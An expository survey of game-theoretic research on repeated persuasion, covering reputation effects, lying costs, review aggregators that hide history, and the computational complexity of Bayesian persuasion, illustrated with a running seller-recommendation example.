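Dividing 4.6 by 0.0134 gives about 343, so on average customers refuse in at most 343 periods. (The use of logarithms follows a later proof by Gossner, 2011.) This limit does not depend on the seller's patience, so losing 343 sales matters little to a seller who is patient enough. In any equilibrium the seller must earn at least as much as imitation would bring, which guarantees a minimum even if all the refusals come first. The table compares this minimum for the 40 percent type and for a type who recommends 49 percent of low-quality goods.

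| Weight on the next period (δ) | Minimum from imitating the 40 percent type | Minimum from imitating the 49 percent type |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| 0.9999 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| 0.99999 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| 0.999999 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The discount factor δ applies from one sale to the next, so the required patience is less extreme than it looks. A seller who discounts the future by 5 percent a year and serves 10,000 customers a year has a δ of about 0.999995. The theorem therefore suits a large platform much better than a shop with a few customers a week.

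The commitment type can be very improbable. Cutting its initial probability from 1/100 to 1/10,000 only doubles the limit on refusals, to 686. Moving the type closer to the ideal scheme raises the limit far more. With the 49 percent type it is about 34,500, because customers need a lot of evidence to tell 49 percent from 50.

### A reputation for partial honesty

The theorems put limits on what the seller earns but say little about how the seller behaves. Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, studied behaviour in a model that matches the running example when the prior is 1/3. Their commitment type recommends every high-quality good and some fixed share of low-quality ones, below the 1/2 at which customers become indifferent. If the seller's reputation is β, then after customers learn the message and the state it becomes

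β′ = β × P(message | state, commitment type) ÷ [β × P(message | state, commitment type) + (1 − β) × P(message | state, strategic seller)].

Suppose a seller has a reputation of 1/4 for being the 40 percent type, and customers expect a strategic seller to recommend 8/15 of low-quality goods (about 53 percent). Overall, they expect 1/4 × 0.4 + 3/4 × 8/15 = 1/2 of low-quality goods to get a "buy", so they are just willing to follow the advice. If the seller recommends a good that turns out to be low-quality, the reputation falls to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If the seller says "don't buy" about a low-quality good, the reputation rises to 0.15/0.5 = 0.3. A "buy" for a high-quality good leaves it at 1/4, since both kinds of seller recommend all high-quality goods.

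The first result of Mathevet and colleagues applies Fudenberg and Levine's theorem. It holds for any starting reputation strictly between 0 and 1, if the seller is sufficiently patient. In every equilibrium, the seller then earns at least approximately what the commitment type would earn if customers recognised it, and at most approximately the commitment payoff. With the 40 percent type, these limits are 0.6 and 2/3. As the type's 40 percent is raised towards 50 percent, the lower limit also approaches 2/3.

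Mathevet and colleagues studied behaviour in the equilibrium that is best for the seller. They computed equilibria for a wide grid of priors, types and levels of patience. In every case the seller's highest equilibrium payoff rose with reputation, and their further proofs assume that it does. They found that the strategic seller's behaviour depends on which of three regions the reputation is in.

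When the seller's reputation is low, the seller recommends just enough low-quality goods to leave customers indifferent, as in the worked update. Losing some reputation is not enough to deter further cheating, so a false "buy" must also lead to a future worse than the best one available at the new reputation. For example, customers may, with some probability, ignore the seller for a time. This loss of trust is called an on-path punishment because it happens even when everyone follows the equilibrium.

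In the middle region, customers strictly prefer to follow the advice. The strategic seller still randomises between lying and honesty about low-quality goods. The change in reputation is exactly enough to make the seller indifferent between the two, so no further punishment is necessary.

When the reputation is very high, the strategic seller recommends every good. Customers know that a strategic seller would lie, but they believe the recommendations because they think they are probably dealing with the commitment type. With the 40 percent type, this requires a reputation of at least 5/6. An honest "don't buy" would convince customers that the seller is the commitment type and let the seller sell every later good, but with a reputation already this high, the improvement is worth less than the lost sale. Mathevet and colleagues mention Toyota's safety recalls and Volkswagen's emissions scandal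 as anecdotal evidence that firms lower their standards at the height of their popularity.

Because of the middle region, reputation can succeed even though, according to the next view, repetition alone leaves the seller with at most 1/3. A false "buy" lowers the seller's reputation and an honest "don't buy" raises it, so the seller in effect moves earnings between the present and the future, whereas an on-path punishment destroys them.

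As the seller becomes more patient, the middle region expands until it covers almost every reputation. The strategic seller's rate of false recommendations then approaches 1/2, the rate in the seller's best scheme, even if the commitment type's rate is much lower. The proof assumes that a patient seller lies more often as the reputation improves, which was true in all but one of the cases computed. The payoff does not reach 2/3, though. The seller is indifferent between lying and honesty in this region, so its payoff equals what it would earn from a mixture of the two that keeps its reputation steady. With the 40 percent type, each lie multiplies the odds that the seller is the commitment type by 0.8, and each honest "don't buy" multiplies them by 1.2. These effects cancel if the seller recommends about 45 percent of low-quality goods, and it then earns about 0.63 on average.

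### When the imitated type is too close to the ideal

The table suggested that a seller who chose to imitate a type just below the ideal of 1/2, such as the 49 percent type, would need great patience to benefit. Mathevet and colleagues prove the stronger result that, at any fixed level of patience, however high, a type close enough to the ideal leaves the seller with little more than 1/3 in every equilibrium, unless the reputation is already close to 1.

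The closer the commitment type is to the ideal, the less customers learn from each message. When customers are indifferent, an honest "don't buy" raises the seller's reputation from 0.25 to 0.30 if they have the 40 percent type in mind, but only to 0.255 if they have the 49 percent type in mind. Building a reputation from 1 percent to 10 percent takes 13 honest descriptions in a row in the first case and 117 in the second. The seller gives up a sale in each of those periods, which is worthwhile only if future earnings rise enough to make up for it. But earnings can't exceed 1 per good, so they can't keep rising by the required amount over hundreds or thousands of tiny steps. Over most of the range, the seller's incentive therefore has to come from on-path punishments, as it would if no commitment type existed.

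Mathevet and colleagues also compared a type who lies in 20 percent of bad states with a type closer to the ideal, who lies in 30 percent. When δ was 0.9 or 0.95, the strategic sender did better with the 20 percent type at every reputation up to 0.85. A much more patient sender did better with the 30 percent type at most reputations. A moderately patient sender should therefore aim for a reputation for being more honest than the ideal scheme requires.

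### Senders who dislike lying

It may seem odd for customers to believe in commitment types, who toss a coin over every low-quality good and follow the result regardless of the consequences. Pei (2023), in *Repeated communication with private lying costs*, replaces these types with senders who have ordinary motives. Every sender earns 1 when the receiver takes the good action and bears a psychological cost c whenever the recommendation doesn't match the state. Only the sender knows c. Pei first assumes that all possible costs are below 1, so every sender would lie to a receiver who believed the advice.

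If a fraction p of states are good, Pei shows that the highest payoff an extremely patient sender with cost c can get is

p × [1 + (C − c) ÷ (2p + C(1 − 2p))],

where C is the highest cost that receivers consider possible. For our seller p is 1/3. A seller with no cost of lying can then earn up to 0.53 if C is 0.5, 0.64 if it is 0.9, and almost 2/3 as it approaches 1. The probability of the highest-cost type does not matter in this limit, as long as it is positive. A seller who actually has the highest cost gets no more than 1/3, since no more trustworthy type is available to imitate.

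In the equilibria Pei constructs, every type of seller at first lies sometimes, and the type with the highest lying cost is honest slightly more often than the others. A seller without scruples can therefore lie, lose some reputation, and rebuild it with honest reports. This phase ends when receivers are certain they face the type with the highest lying cost, or when the seller has used up the lies the equilibrium allows. After that, either the seller tells the truth and receivers believe the reports, or the seller lies and receivers ignore them.

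This guarantee is weaker than Fudenberg and Levine's because their theorem applies to every equilibrium, whereas Pei's formula gives the best one. Pei calls the main result a proof of concept. A high cost of lying also does not turn a seller into a commitment type. Suppose a seller with a cost of exactly 1 randomised in every period. That seller would have to be indifferent between always lying and always being honest, and would earn 1/3 either way. A seller with no cost of lying could then also lie every time, save a cost of 1 on two thirds of goods, and earn 1/3 + 2/3 = 1. But receivers who see the record will not be fooled that often, so the first seller cannot randomise in every period in equilibrium.

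Pei then allows for ethical senders, whose cost of lying is at least 1 and who would rather be honest with a trusting receiver. If senders can also send free messages with no fixed meaning, ethical senders can identify themselves in the first period. The others gain nothing by pretending to be ethical, because they would then have to be honest and would earn 1/3. If senders can only recommend actions, ethical senders can make the others worse off. The others can then reach their commitment payoffs if and only if the highest possible cost, multiplied by the lowest ethical cost minus 1, is at most 2.

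Suppose the only ethical seller customers consider has a cost of 1.5. Multiplying this by 0.5 gives 0.75, so the condition holds. If customers think the seller might also have a cost of 5, the product is 2.5, and sellers without scruples fall short in every equilibrium. To earn more than 1/3, they need ethical sellers to lie occasionally too, since otherwise any lie reveals that the seller is not ethical. The seller with a cost of 1.5 will lie only if lying is worthwhile in equilibrium. A very scrupulous type gives that seller a better option, which is to copy the scrupulous type's more honest behaviour, so the possibility of such a type can reduce what a dishonest seller gains.

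### Reputations for keeping promises

Customers can sometimes check more easily whether a firm kept its promise than whether it described the facts correctly. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022), in *A reputation for honesty*, study a firm that tells each customer what it intends to do. An honest firm chooses its promises strategically but keeps them whenever it can, while an opportunistic firm may break them. Customers see whether the firm kept its earlier promises.

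In one example, a firm's cost of providing high quality is equally likely to be low or high. Providing high quality to a trusting customer earns the firm 1 when the cost is low and −1 when it is high, so a reputation for always providing high quality is worth 0 on average. If customers instead trust the firm to keep its word, it can promise high quality when the cost is low and make no such promise when the cost is high, which earns it 1/2 on average.

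But customers may not give the firm that trust. An earlier draft, *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020), constructs an equilibrium in which customers take a promise of high quality as a sign that the firm is opportunistic. Even an honest firm then promises low quality and delivers it, so customers stay away and the firm earns 0. Because no firm ever promises high quality, customers never see evidence that could prove them wrong.

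Customers cannot sustain this belief if each action is sometimes impossible. A contractor may be too ill to do good work, or an inspection may rule out bad work. An honest contractor who can only do good work on a given day has to promise it, so customers can no longer assume that only opportunists make that promise. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that if every combination of feasible actions can occur, and the firm nearly always knows which actions will be feasible when it makes its promise, a patient firm earns close to its commitment payoff in every equilibrium. The result covers commitments without randomisation, so it does not guarantee the seller's 2/3. It can also fail if customers see the full history of promises and actions, because the firm must then both keep its word and make the promises that customers expect from an honest firm.

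### Reputations that wear out

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, raise a serious difficulty for all reputations of this kind. When customers have only imperfect evidence of a strategic seller's behaviour, they eventually learn that the seller is strategic, and the reputation disappears. In the running example, a patient strategic seller recommends about half of low-quality goods and the commitment type recommends only 40 percent, so a long enough record reveals the difference. A reputation that starts at 1/4 falls to 1/100 after roughly 260 goods. It keeps drifting towards zero, and a seller with no reputation left earns at most 1/3 per good on average.

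Mathevet and colleagues reply that the seller's payoff depends on how patient the seller is relative to how fast buyers learn. If the commitment type recommends 49 percent of low-quality goods, the same fall takes about 26,000 goods instead of 260. If they choose a type close enough to the ideal, and then a seller patient enough for that type, the loss comes so late that it barely affects the seller's discounted earnings. This is why Fudenberg and Levine's theorem and the result of Cripps and colleagues can both be true.

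The reply settles what the seller earns, but it is less reassuring to a late customer who wants to know whether an old platform still deserves trust. Learning can also stop under other assumptions. In Pei's model, the evidence does not meet the conditions of the theorem by Cripps and colleagues, and all types may end up behaving alike before receivers learn which one they face. Mailath and Samuelson (2001) give reputation a lasting role by allowing types to change, as might happen when a firm gets new owners. Customers then never have enough evidence to be certain about the current seller.

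### When the wish to look unbiased destroys information

In Morris (2001), *Political Correctness*, concern for reputation makes advice worse. A good adviser wants what the receiver wants, while a biased one always wants the same action. Suppose a customer thinks the two kinds are equally likely, and a biased adviser says "buy" about every good. If good advisers are honest, a "buy" for a high-quality good leaves the adviser's reputation at 1/2, since both kinds would say it, while a "don't buy" raises it to 1. A good adviser who hopes to help many later customers is tempted to say "don't buy" about a high-quality good, even though this lowers today's customer's payoff by 1. Once customers expect this, they learn less from a "buy", and Morris shows that in the end they may learn nothing from the advice.

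*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) describes a mechanic who knows whether a car needs a new engine or only a tune-up. Bad mechanics always replace the engine. A good mechanic who fears being taken for a bad one will do a tune-up even when the car needs an engine. Motorists foresee this and stop hiring even a mechanic who wants to serve them well.

These results are consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's theorem, which depends on what types of seller customers think they might face. If customers give some probability to a type who is always honest, a patient seller can imitate that type, and customers will follow the seller's advice after a limited number of refusals. But this works only if customers keep learning while they refuse. Motorists who have stopped hiring the mechanic see no more repairs, so the mechanic cannot regain their trust. The seller faces the same problem if customers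 find out a good's quality only when somebody buys it.

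## The view that repetition is not enough without a well-designed record

A patient seller does well in Fudenberg and Levine's theorems because customers think they might be facing a commitment type. But in Best and Quigley's model, everyone knows the seller is strategic, so only the fear of losing customers' trust can keep the seller from cheating. They find that this fear can sustain honesty, but using it to sustain exaggeration costs the seller a lot of profit, and the seller can do better when customers see less of the record.

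### What a lie has to cost

If every customer sees all the earlier messages and the true quality of every earlier good, a patient seller can be honest in equilibrium. Customers follow the advice until a recommended good turns out to be of low quality, then ignore the seller forever. A lie earns the seller 1 today but loses 1/3 per good from the next period on, so honesty is optimal if δ/(3(1 − δ)) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 3/4. The seller earns 1/3 on average, and customers never carry out their threat because the seller never lies.

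To exaggerate by recommending half of the low-quality goods at random, the seller must be equally willing to say "buy" and "don't buy" about the same good. Saying "buy" earns 1 more today, so it must reduce later earnings by exactly 1. If the loss were smaller, the seller would recommend every low-quality good, and if it were larger, the seller would recommend none. Because the scheme involves lying, customers must impose this loss repeatedly, even when the seller follows the scheme. A short-run customer gains nothing by punishing the seller, so the punishment is a period of babbling, in which the seller recommends everything and the customer does best to ignore the recommendations.

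For a very patient seller, three periods of babbling are enough to cancel the gain from one lie. Under the 2/3 scheme, the seller lies about one good in three, so customers listen for three goods on average and then ignore the next three. The seller therefore earns 2/3 during the half of the time when customers listen and nothing during the rest.

| Low-quality goods recommended while customers listen | Seller earns while they listen | Share of the time they listen | Seller's average | Customers' average surplus |
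|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | all | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| one in four | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| one in two | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 |

No cleverer pattern of trust and punishment would earn the seller more. Best and Quigley (2016) give a short argument for this in *Honestly Dishonest*, an early version of the work. Customers don't follow a "buy" recommendation if they know that the seller recommends every low-quality good. So whenever customers follow recommendations, the seller must be willing to say "don't buy" about a low-quality good. By chance, a seller could say this about every low-quality good. Because the seller is indifferent each time, doing so does not lower the seller's expected payoff. But such a seller sells only high-quality goods and earns at most 1/3 on average, so the equilibrium payoff cannot exceed 1/3.

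Customers would much rather have the honest seller, but Best and Quigley warn that the seller has little incentive to switch. The seller's indifference depends on all customers being equally easy to persuade. Suppose one customer in ten buys only if she is almost certain of high quality. A seller who could commit would still exaggerate, earning 0.6 from the 2/3 scheme and 1/3 from honesty. A seller who has only the record keeps just the earnings from high-quality goods. These are 0.3 under the 2/3 scheme and 1/3 under honesty, so this seller prefers to be honest.

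### Honest sellers pay for bad reviews

Real reviews are sometimes wrong. Suppose that a review matches the good's quality with probability p, which is above 1/2. A lie then gets a bad review only with probability p, so each bad review has to cost the seller 1/p for the expected cost of a lie to be 1. But a share 1 − p of high-quality goods get bad reviews too. Even a perfectly honest seller therefore loses (1 − p)/p on each high-quality good, on average, and earns

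1/3 × [1 − (1 − p)/p] = (2p − 1)/(3p).

If reviews are right 80 percent of the time, a bad review has to cost the seller 1.25, each high-quality sale is worth only 0.75 to the seller, and average earnings fall to 0.25. In this equilibrium, customers stop listening after a bad review even though everyone knows the seller was honest and the review was a mistake. If customers kept listening after bad reviews, the seller would start to lie.

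A short-run customer who sees the full record believes a "buy" only if the seller would lose at least 1/p from a bad review of that particular good. The seller therefore loses from each mistaken review, however long the record is. In many repeated games between long-run players, judging the seller on thousands of reviews at once would average out the mistakes, but that doesn't work with short-run customers. Best and Quigley derive this from a general result that Fudenberg and Levine published in 1994 on games between one patient player and a series of short-run opponents.

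### When a full record is enough

The same reasoning covers any finite number of states, for senders who care only about the receiver's action. If the sender uses several messages in one state, each of the more profitable ones must carry a punishment that cancels its advantage, so the sender keeps only what the least profitable one earns. With perfect monitoring, the most that a patient sender can earn on average is the highest value, over all schemes that receivers understand, of

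Σ μ(ω) × (lowest payoff from any message sent in state ω).

A sender with commitment keeps the average payoff in each state instead of the lowest. In one-shot cheap talk, the sender gets only the lowest payoff from any message in any state. For the scheme that recommends half of the low-quality goods, the sender gets 2/3 with commitment, 1/3 when keeping only the lowest payoff in each state, and 0 in one-shot cheap talk.

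Best and Quigley's main theorem follows from this comparison. Except in knife-edge cases and cases where the sender has nothing to gain from persuasion, a patient sender with a full public record can earn the commitment payoff if and only if monitoring is perfect and an optimal scheme sends a single message in each state.

*Honestly Dishonest* calls a scheme honest if it assigns a single message to each state, even if the messages are vague. A seller can be honest in this sense and still exaggerate a lot. Suppose that goods are worth anything from 0 to 3 to the customer, with every value equally likely. The average is 1.5, so she won't pay the price of 2 without advice. The seller recommends every good worth at least 1. Recommended goods are worth 2 on average, so she buys them, and the seller sells two goods in three. Half of the goods sold are worth less than their price. But the rule allows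 only one message for each value, so if the seller ever recommends a good worth 0.8, later customers will recognise the breach. The threat of being ignored is then enough to hold a patient seller to the rule, and the seller can keep selling two goods in three.

When quality comes in only a few grades, a seller who needs to persuade buyers almost always has to randomise, and so cannot reach the commitment payoff with a full record alone.

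### A coin that customers can check afterwards

The 2/3 scheme is wasteful to enforce because later customers never see the coin toss, so they have to punish permitted exaggerations as well as breaches. Best and Quigley's first remedy is to show them how the coin landed, but only after the sale.

At the start of each period, the seller shakes a coin in a cup in front of the customer, puts the cup down and peeks under it without letting her see the coin. The seller then looks at the good and says "don't buy" only if the good is of low quality and the coin shows tails. The customer decides whether to buy. Afterwards she lifts the cup and records how the coin landed along with her review.

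When the customer chooses, she faces the usual 2/3 scheme, and her belief after "buy" is 1/2. Later customers face no randomness, because each combination of quality and coin has one correct message. They stop trusting the seller only if a low-quality good got a "buy" on tails. With perfect reviews this never happens in equilibrium, so a seller with a δ of at least 0.6 earns the full 2/3. The device also answers the objection that nobody can check whether a sender is following a random rule.

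The coin must stay hidden until the customer has decided. If she saw heads beforehand, she would know that the seller would recommend the good regardless of its quality, and she would ignore the advice.

Noisy reviews do much less damage when customers can check the coin. Customers can excuse every bad review that comes with heads, so the seller keeps the 1 earned on a low-quality good whenever the coin allows a "buy". A high-quality good brings an undeserved punishment of 1/p only if the coin shows tails and the review is wrong, which costs (1 − p)/(2p) on average. The seller earns

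1/3 × [1 − (1 − p)/(2p)] + 2/3 × 1/2 = (5p − 1)/(6p).

| Reviews that are right | Seller's best average with a full record | With a full record and the coin and cup |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 90 percent | 0.296 | 0.648 |
| 80 percent | 0.250 | 0.625 |
| 60 percent | 0.111 | 0.556 |

The seller earns more than 1/2 even when reviews are little better than guesses. Customers still learn without error how the coin landed, so they can avoid ever punishing the seller for saying "buy" when it lands heads.

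The device does not need a real coin. Best and Quigley point out that cryptographers already have a suitable tool, a commitment scheme, which seals a number so that nobody can read it until its owner opens it and the owner cannot change it in the meantime. But a seller who could choose the number would seal "heads" every time, so the customer also has to know that the number is random, as she does when she watches the seller shake the cup.

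### A rating that hides the history

Best and Quigley's second remedy, the review aggregator, removes information from the record instead of adding to it. A platform collects the reviews and tells customers only whether the seller's rating is good or bad. A good rating lasts for a fixed number of goods, after which the platform counts the bad reviews. If there are few enough, the seller starts another period with a good rating. Otherwise the rating turns bad for a fixed time, during which the seller's recommendations are uninformative and customers ignore them. Customers never learn how close the next count is. The seller knows when it will happen but doesn't see the individual reviews.

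Suppose, for example, that reviews are right 80 percent of the time, each test covers 10,000 goods, and the seller fails with 2,950 or more bad reviews. A seller who recommends 40 percent of low-quality goods can expect about 2,800 bad reviews, with a standard deviation of 45, and so fails fewer than one test in 2,000. A seller who recommends 43 percent can expect 2,960 and fails more often than not. If a bad rating lasts for another 10,000 goods, a seller who recommended everything would gain 4,000 sales before the test and lose about 6,000 after it. A patient seller will therefore stay close to 40 percent and earn about 0.6, compared with at most 0.25 if the same reviews were in a full public record.

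The test works only because customers cannot follow the count. If few low-quality goods have turned up and the test is near, the seller may have enough room under the limit to recommend every remaining good safely. Any customer who knew she had arrived at such a moment would refuse to buy, and the seller would again bear a separate loss from each bad review. A customer who sees only "good" can't tell when she has arrived. She can judge the advice only by its average quality over the whole period, and on average a "buy" is more likely to be right than wrong.

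Best and Quigley say that publishing the reviews late would not generally be enough, because a customer who knew her place in the queue could still work out when the seller was likely to cheat. They contrast their aggregator with earlier models of feedback systems by Dellarocas and by Doraszelski and Escobar, which never exceeded the limits from Fudenberg and Levine's 1994 result.

The 2017 working paper proves that an aggregator can bring the seller's earnings as close as one likes to the commitment payoff. In the 2024 journal version, Best and Quigley state the stronger result that a record of coarse summary statistics can support, without loss, any communication equilibrium that the sender prefers to one-shot cheap talk, including Bayesian persuasion. The seller in the example can therefore earn the full 2/3.

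Customers may have less reason to welcome the aggregator. With a full record and reviews that are right 80 percent of the time, the best equilibrium gives them a surplus of 0.25, the same as the seller. An aggregator that lets nearly half of recommended goods get bad reviews gives almost the whole surplus to the seller, while one that allows only slightly more than 20 percent enforces near-honesty and gives each side about 1/3. In Best and Quigley's account of an online marketplace, a platform that takes a share of sellers' earnings chooses between these limits according to which side of the market is harder to attract. If customers join whatever their surplus, the platform sets a lenient test. (They assume that the platform runs the test it has announced, which is a matter of dispute in itself.)

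### Rationing the word "buy"

A platform without reviews could still count messages, for example by allowing the seller 200 "buy" recommendations for every 300 goods, the proportion that the 2/3 scheme calls for. This can work if the seller serves 300 customers at the same time, because the seller doesn't care which customers buy and so is willing to recommend the 100 or so high-quality goods and share out the remaining recommendations at random. Best and Quigley suggest that a 2002 US rule on brokers' recommendations may have worked this way. But the seller is just as willing to hand out all 200 at random, which would make the advice worthless.

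Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, build a general theory on this idea. They assume that a sender can cheat undetected as long as each message appears as often as it should, and they ask which schemes give the sender nothing to gain from such cheating. The seller's 2/3 scheme is one of them, because sales stay the same if the seller gives a "buy" to one good instead of another.

When customers arrive one after another, the seller does care about the order, because a sale today is worth slightly more than a sale tomorrow. The seller would therefore use all 200 recommendations on the first 200 goods, and customers who expected this would ignore them. A ration that allowed for discounting could make the seller indifferent again, but Best and Quigley object that the platform would need to know the seller's discount factor, δ, exactly. A seller only a little more impatient than the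 platform thought would strictly prefer to say "buy" every time.

*Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback* (Jain, 2026) reaches a much more favourable result for rationing. A single receiver who stays throughout counts the messages in each block of periods. Once the sender has used up the quota for one message, the receiver treats any further use of it as a different message. Jain shows that this lets a sender who cares only about the receiver's action earn the commitment payoff, even though the receiver never learns whether the advice was right. An earlier paper by Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos finds that repetition without feedback gives such a sender nothing extra. The results differ because the papers define equilibrium differently. Kuvalekar and colleagues require every choice to be exactly optimal, whereas Jain allows each party to pass up a small gain, and a patient sender gains little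 by using up the good messages early.

The review aggregator needs no such tolerance, because it counts bad reviews instead of messages. If reviews are right 80 percent of the time, recommending a low-quality good adds 0.8 to the expected count, while recommending a high-quality one adds only 0.2. The seller therefore has a positive reason to prioritize high-quality goods.

### Why the reputation models give a better answer

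Like Best and Quigley, Mathevet and colleagues assume perfect monitoring and let customers see the full record, but they find that a patient seller can earn close to 2/3. The two sets of assumptions differ only in whether customers give any probability to a commitment type who exaggerates at random.

That assumption matters at only one step of the argument for the 1/3 limit. The argument starts from the fact that customers never follow a "buy" if they know the seller recommends every low-quality good. Once commitment types are possible, customers can follow the advice of a strategic seller who recommends every low-quality good, provided the seller's reputation is good enough. A seller who by chance says "don't buy" about a series of low-quality goods is then no longer limited to selling high-quality goods. Each of these messages improves the seller's reputation, which the seller can later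 use to sell low-quality goods to customers who still believe the advice.

Best and Quigley acknowledge in a footnote that persuasion can sometimes do well with a full record if people believe that such types may exist. Even if people initially give this a probability of only 1/10,000, a sufficiently patient seller can earn close to 2/3, but if the probability is zero, no amount of patience gets the seller above 1/3. Cripps and colleagues showed that the reputation also wears out, which leaves the seller in the situation that Best and Quigley describe.

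This result depends heavily on a tiny probability, which is a reason for caution, and Vong (2026) gives another. In *The fragility of reputation effects*, short-run players are unsure both which type they face and how the signals they see are generated. A customer might see a record that fits the 40 percent type perfectly and attribute it to something odd about the reviews. Vong shows that even a vanishingly small amount of such mistaken scepticism can eliminate the benefit of reputation, so that a patient player earns no more than in a game without commitment types. The seller with perfect reviews would then earn at most 1/3.

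A well-designed record works regardless of what customers suspect about the seller's character. Even if they are certain that the seller is an opportunist, they can still follow the advice when the rating is good, provided they know how the test works. Where a platform exists to run the test, the record is therefore a more robust way to reach 2/3 than reputation. A seller without such a platform has to rely on reputation or settle for honesty.

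### How much difference the record makes

Best and Quigley's aggregator does better with longer tests, because more reviews make the count more precise. But longer records can have the opposite effect if customers have to interpret the records themselves. In some models, a seller chooses the quality of each good, and customers see only how many of the last K goods were bad. Customers think the seller may be a type who always provides high quality. When K is large, a single bad good hardly changes the count, so customers have little reason to stay away and the seller can get away with an occasional lapse. A lapse stands out more when K is small, and the seller is sure to keep up a good reputation only when K is below some limit. The aggregator avoids this problem because it applies its own rule to determine when a seller has failed, so a customer who sees "bad" does not have to judge how serious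 the lapses were.

Hiding the record might still bring only a small gain. In *Performance Feedback in Long-Run Relationships*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) compare repeated games in which everyone sees the signals about past performance with games in which only a mediator sees them. They find that withholding feedback has little value. As players become more patient, the loss from imperfect monitoring shrinks at a similar rate in both cases, as a power of 1 − δ, where δ is the discount factor.

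This comparison doesn't carry over to the seller because it concerns relationships in which patient players can come close to full efficiency even when all the signals are public. Hiding the signals in those relationships can only change how fast the players get there. With short-run customers and a full record, the seller's best average stays at 0.25 when reviews are right 80 percent of the time, even as δ approaches 1. An aggregator that hides the history can raise it to about 2/3, a gain of more than 0.4 per good however patient the seller is.

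If the customer stays for the whole relationship, the seller can gain even more than commitment would allow. *Honestly Dishonest* cites a theorem by Margaria and Smolin for this case. The customer values future advice, so the seller can threaten to withhold it unless she accepts some bad purchases now. Best and Quigley exclude such threats by assuming that each customer buys once, so the seller can influence her only through her beliefs about the good.

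## The computational case for recommending only what receivers would accept

A record, a law or a reputation can give customers a reason to believe a seller. Computer scientists who study persuasion usually start with the seller's problem, in which a platform must write a program that turns what it knows about each good into a recommendation. They generally require the program to be persuasive, meaning that it never makes a recommendation that an informed and rational customer would reject. Economists had already shown that the seller loses nothing under this restriction. Computer scientists have added that it makes good programs much easier to find, and that a seller can often satisfy it while still learning about the goods.

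The approach still requires commitment, because customers must believe that the platform runs the program it describes. In the journal version of their paper, Zu and colleagues argue that the software itself acts as a commitment device, because platforms design their information policies as software in advance and are unlikely to change them often. But a platform can rewrite its software, and customers usually can't inspect it. The computational argument is therefore most useful to a platform that has another reason to keep its word.

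### Why the constraint makes the problem easier

A seller who ignores the constraint can use any number of messages, with any probabilities. To calculate a scheme's earnings, the seller must work out the customer's belief after each message and predict her response. Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Persuasion*, point out that the resulting payoff need not be linear, convex or even continuous in the scheme. In the running example, the seller's earnings rise steadily to 2/3 as the share of low-quality goods recommended rises to 1/2, then drop to 0 above that share. A program that looked for improvements by raising the share in small steps would eventually pass 1/2 and earn nothing.

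With the constraint, the seller needs only one message per action. Let h be the probability of saying "buy" about a high-quality good and l the probability of saying it about a low-quality one. The best scheme solves this linear program:

maximise (1/3)h + (2/3)l

subject to

(1/3)h − (2/3)l ≥ 0, so that the customer accepts "buy";

(2/3)(1 − l) − (1/3)(1 − h) ≥ 0, so that she accepts "don't buy";

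and h and l both between 0 and 1.

The first condition implies the second, so the permitted pairs (h, l) form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1/2). The seller's objective is linear, so it reaches its maximum at a corner. The seller therefore has only three schemes to compare: never recommending, honesty and the 2/3 scheme, which earns the most.

In *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, Dughmi and Xu (2015) write the general program with one variable for each state-action pair. With 100 states and 10 actions, the program has 1,000 variables and 90 persuasiveness conditions, which is a small problem for a computer.

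The program can calculate the sender's payoff by assuming that receivers follow every recommendation, because it is restricted to schemes under which they would. It therefore doesn't need to predict what a receiver does after rejecting one. This is easy to predict when a customer can only buy or walk away, but a customer who rejects one of fifty products might choose any of the other forty-nine.

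This advantage shrinks if receivers follow good advice only approximately. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (2024) studies a receiver who may choose any action that is not much worse than the best one. Each message must describe a set of actions she might take, and the number of such sets grows exponentially with the number of actions, so in general the simple linear program is efficient only if there are few actions. Having few states also helps, because many of the sets then cannot occur.

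### Too many states

The linear program also becomes unwieldy when there are many states. Dughmi and Xu give the example of an adviser who recommends one of two stocks. Each stock is equally likely to be poor, moderate or volatile, independently of the other. The investor cares only about short-term returns, which are 0 for a poor stock, slightly more than 1 for a moderate one and 2 for a volatile one. The adviser cares about long-term returns, which are 1 for a moderate stock and 0 otherwise.

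If the adviser reveals everything, the investor picks a moderate stock only when neither stock is volatile, and the adviser earns 1/3 on average. Saying nothing also earns 1/3. The adviser can earn 5/9 by recommending the moderate stock when exactly one is moderate and choosing at random otherwise. The investor follows the recommendation because the recommended stock has a slightly higher short-term return on average than the other. Two stocks give only nine states, but twenty would give about 3.5 billion, each with twenty variables.

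Dughmi and Xu show that the difficulty depends on how the options are related:

- **Independent options with the same distribution.** A program can find an optimal scheme in time polynomial in the number of options and the number of quality levels. Some optimal scheme treats all options alike, so the program needs to track only the quality distribution of a recommended option and that of one it passes over. Finding which pairs of distributions are possible is closely related to a solved problem about auctions with identical bidders.
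- **Independent options with different distributions.** Computing the sender's best expected payoff is #P-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Dughmi and Xu leave open whether a program could still draw recommendations from an optimal scheme without computing its payoff.
- **Any joint distribution, available only through samples.** A program can come within ε of the best payoff using recommendations that are at most ε worse for the receiver than her best alternative. Its running time is polynomial in the number of actions and 1/ε.

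In the third case, the program draws a large sample of states, inserts the true state among them, solves the linear program for the sample and makes the solution's recommendation for the true state. The guarantee can require very large samples. With two actions, payoffs between −1 and 1, and an ε of 0.1, the formula in the proof gives a sample size of about 45 million draws.

The two small errors are unavoidable in general. Dughmi and Xu prove that no algorithm limited to a bounded number of samples can always be exactly persuasive and come within any fixed distance less than 1 of the best payoff. Nor can such an algorithm always be exactly optimal while keeping the receiver's possible loss below any fixed amount less than 1/4. The proofs use pairs of distributions that are almost impossible to tell apart by sampling but require different schemes. A sender who knows the prior only from experience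 must therefore either risk giving unpersuasive advice or rule out the hardest cases.

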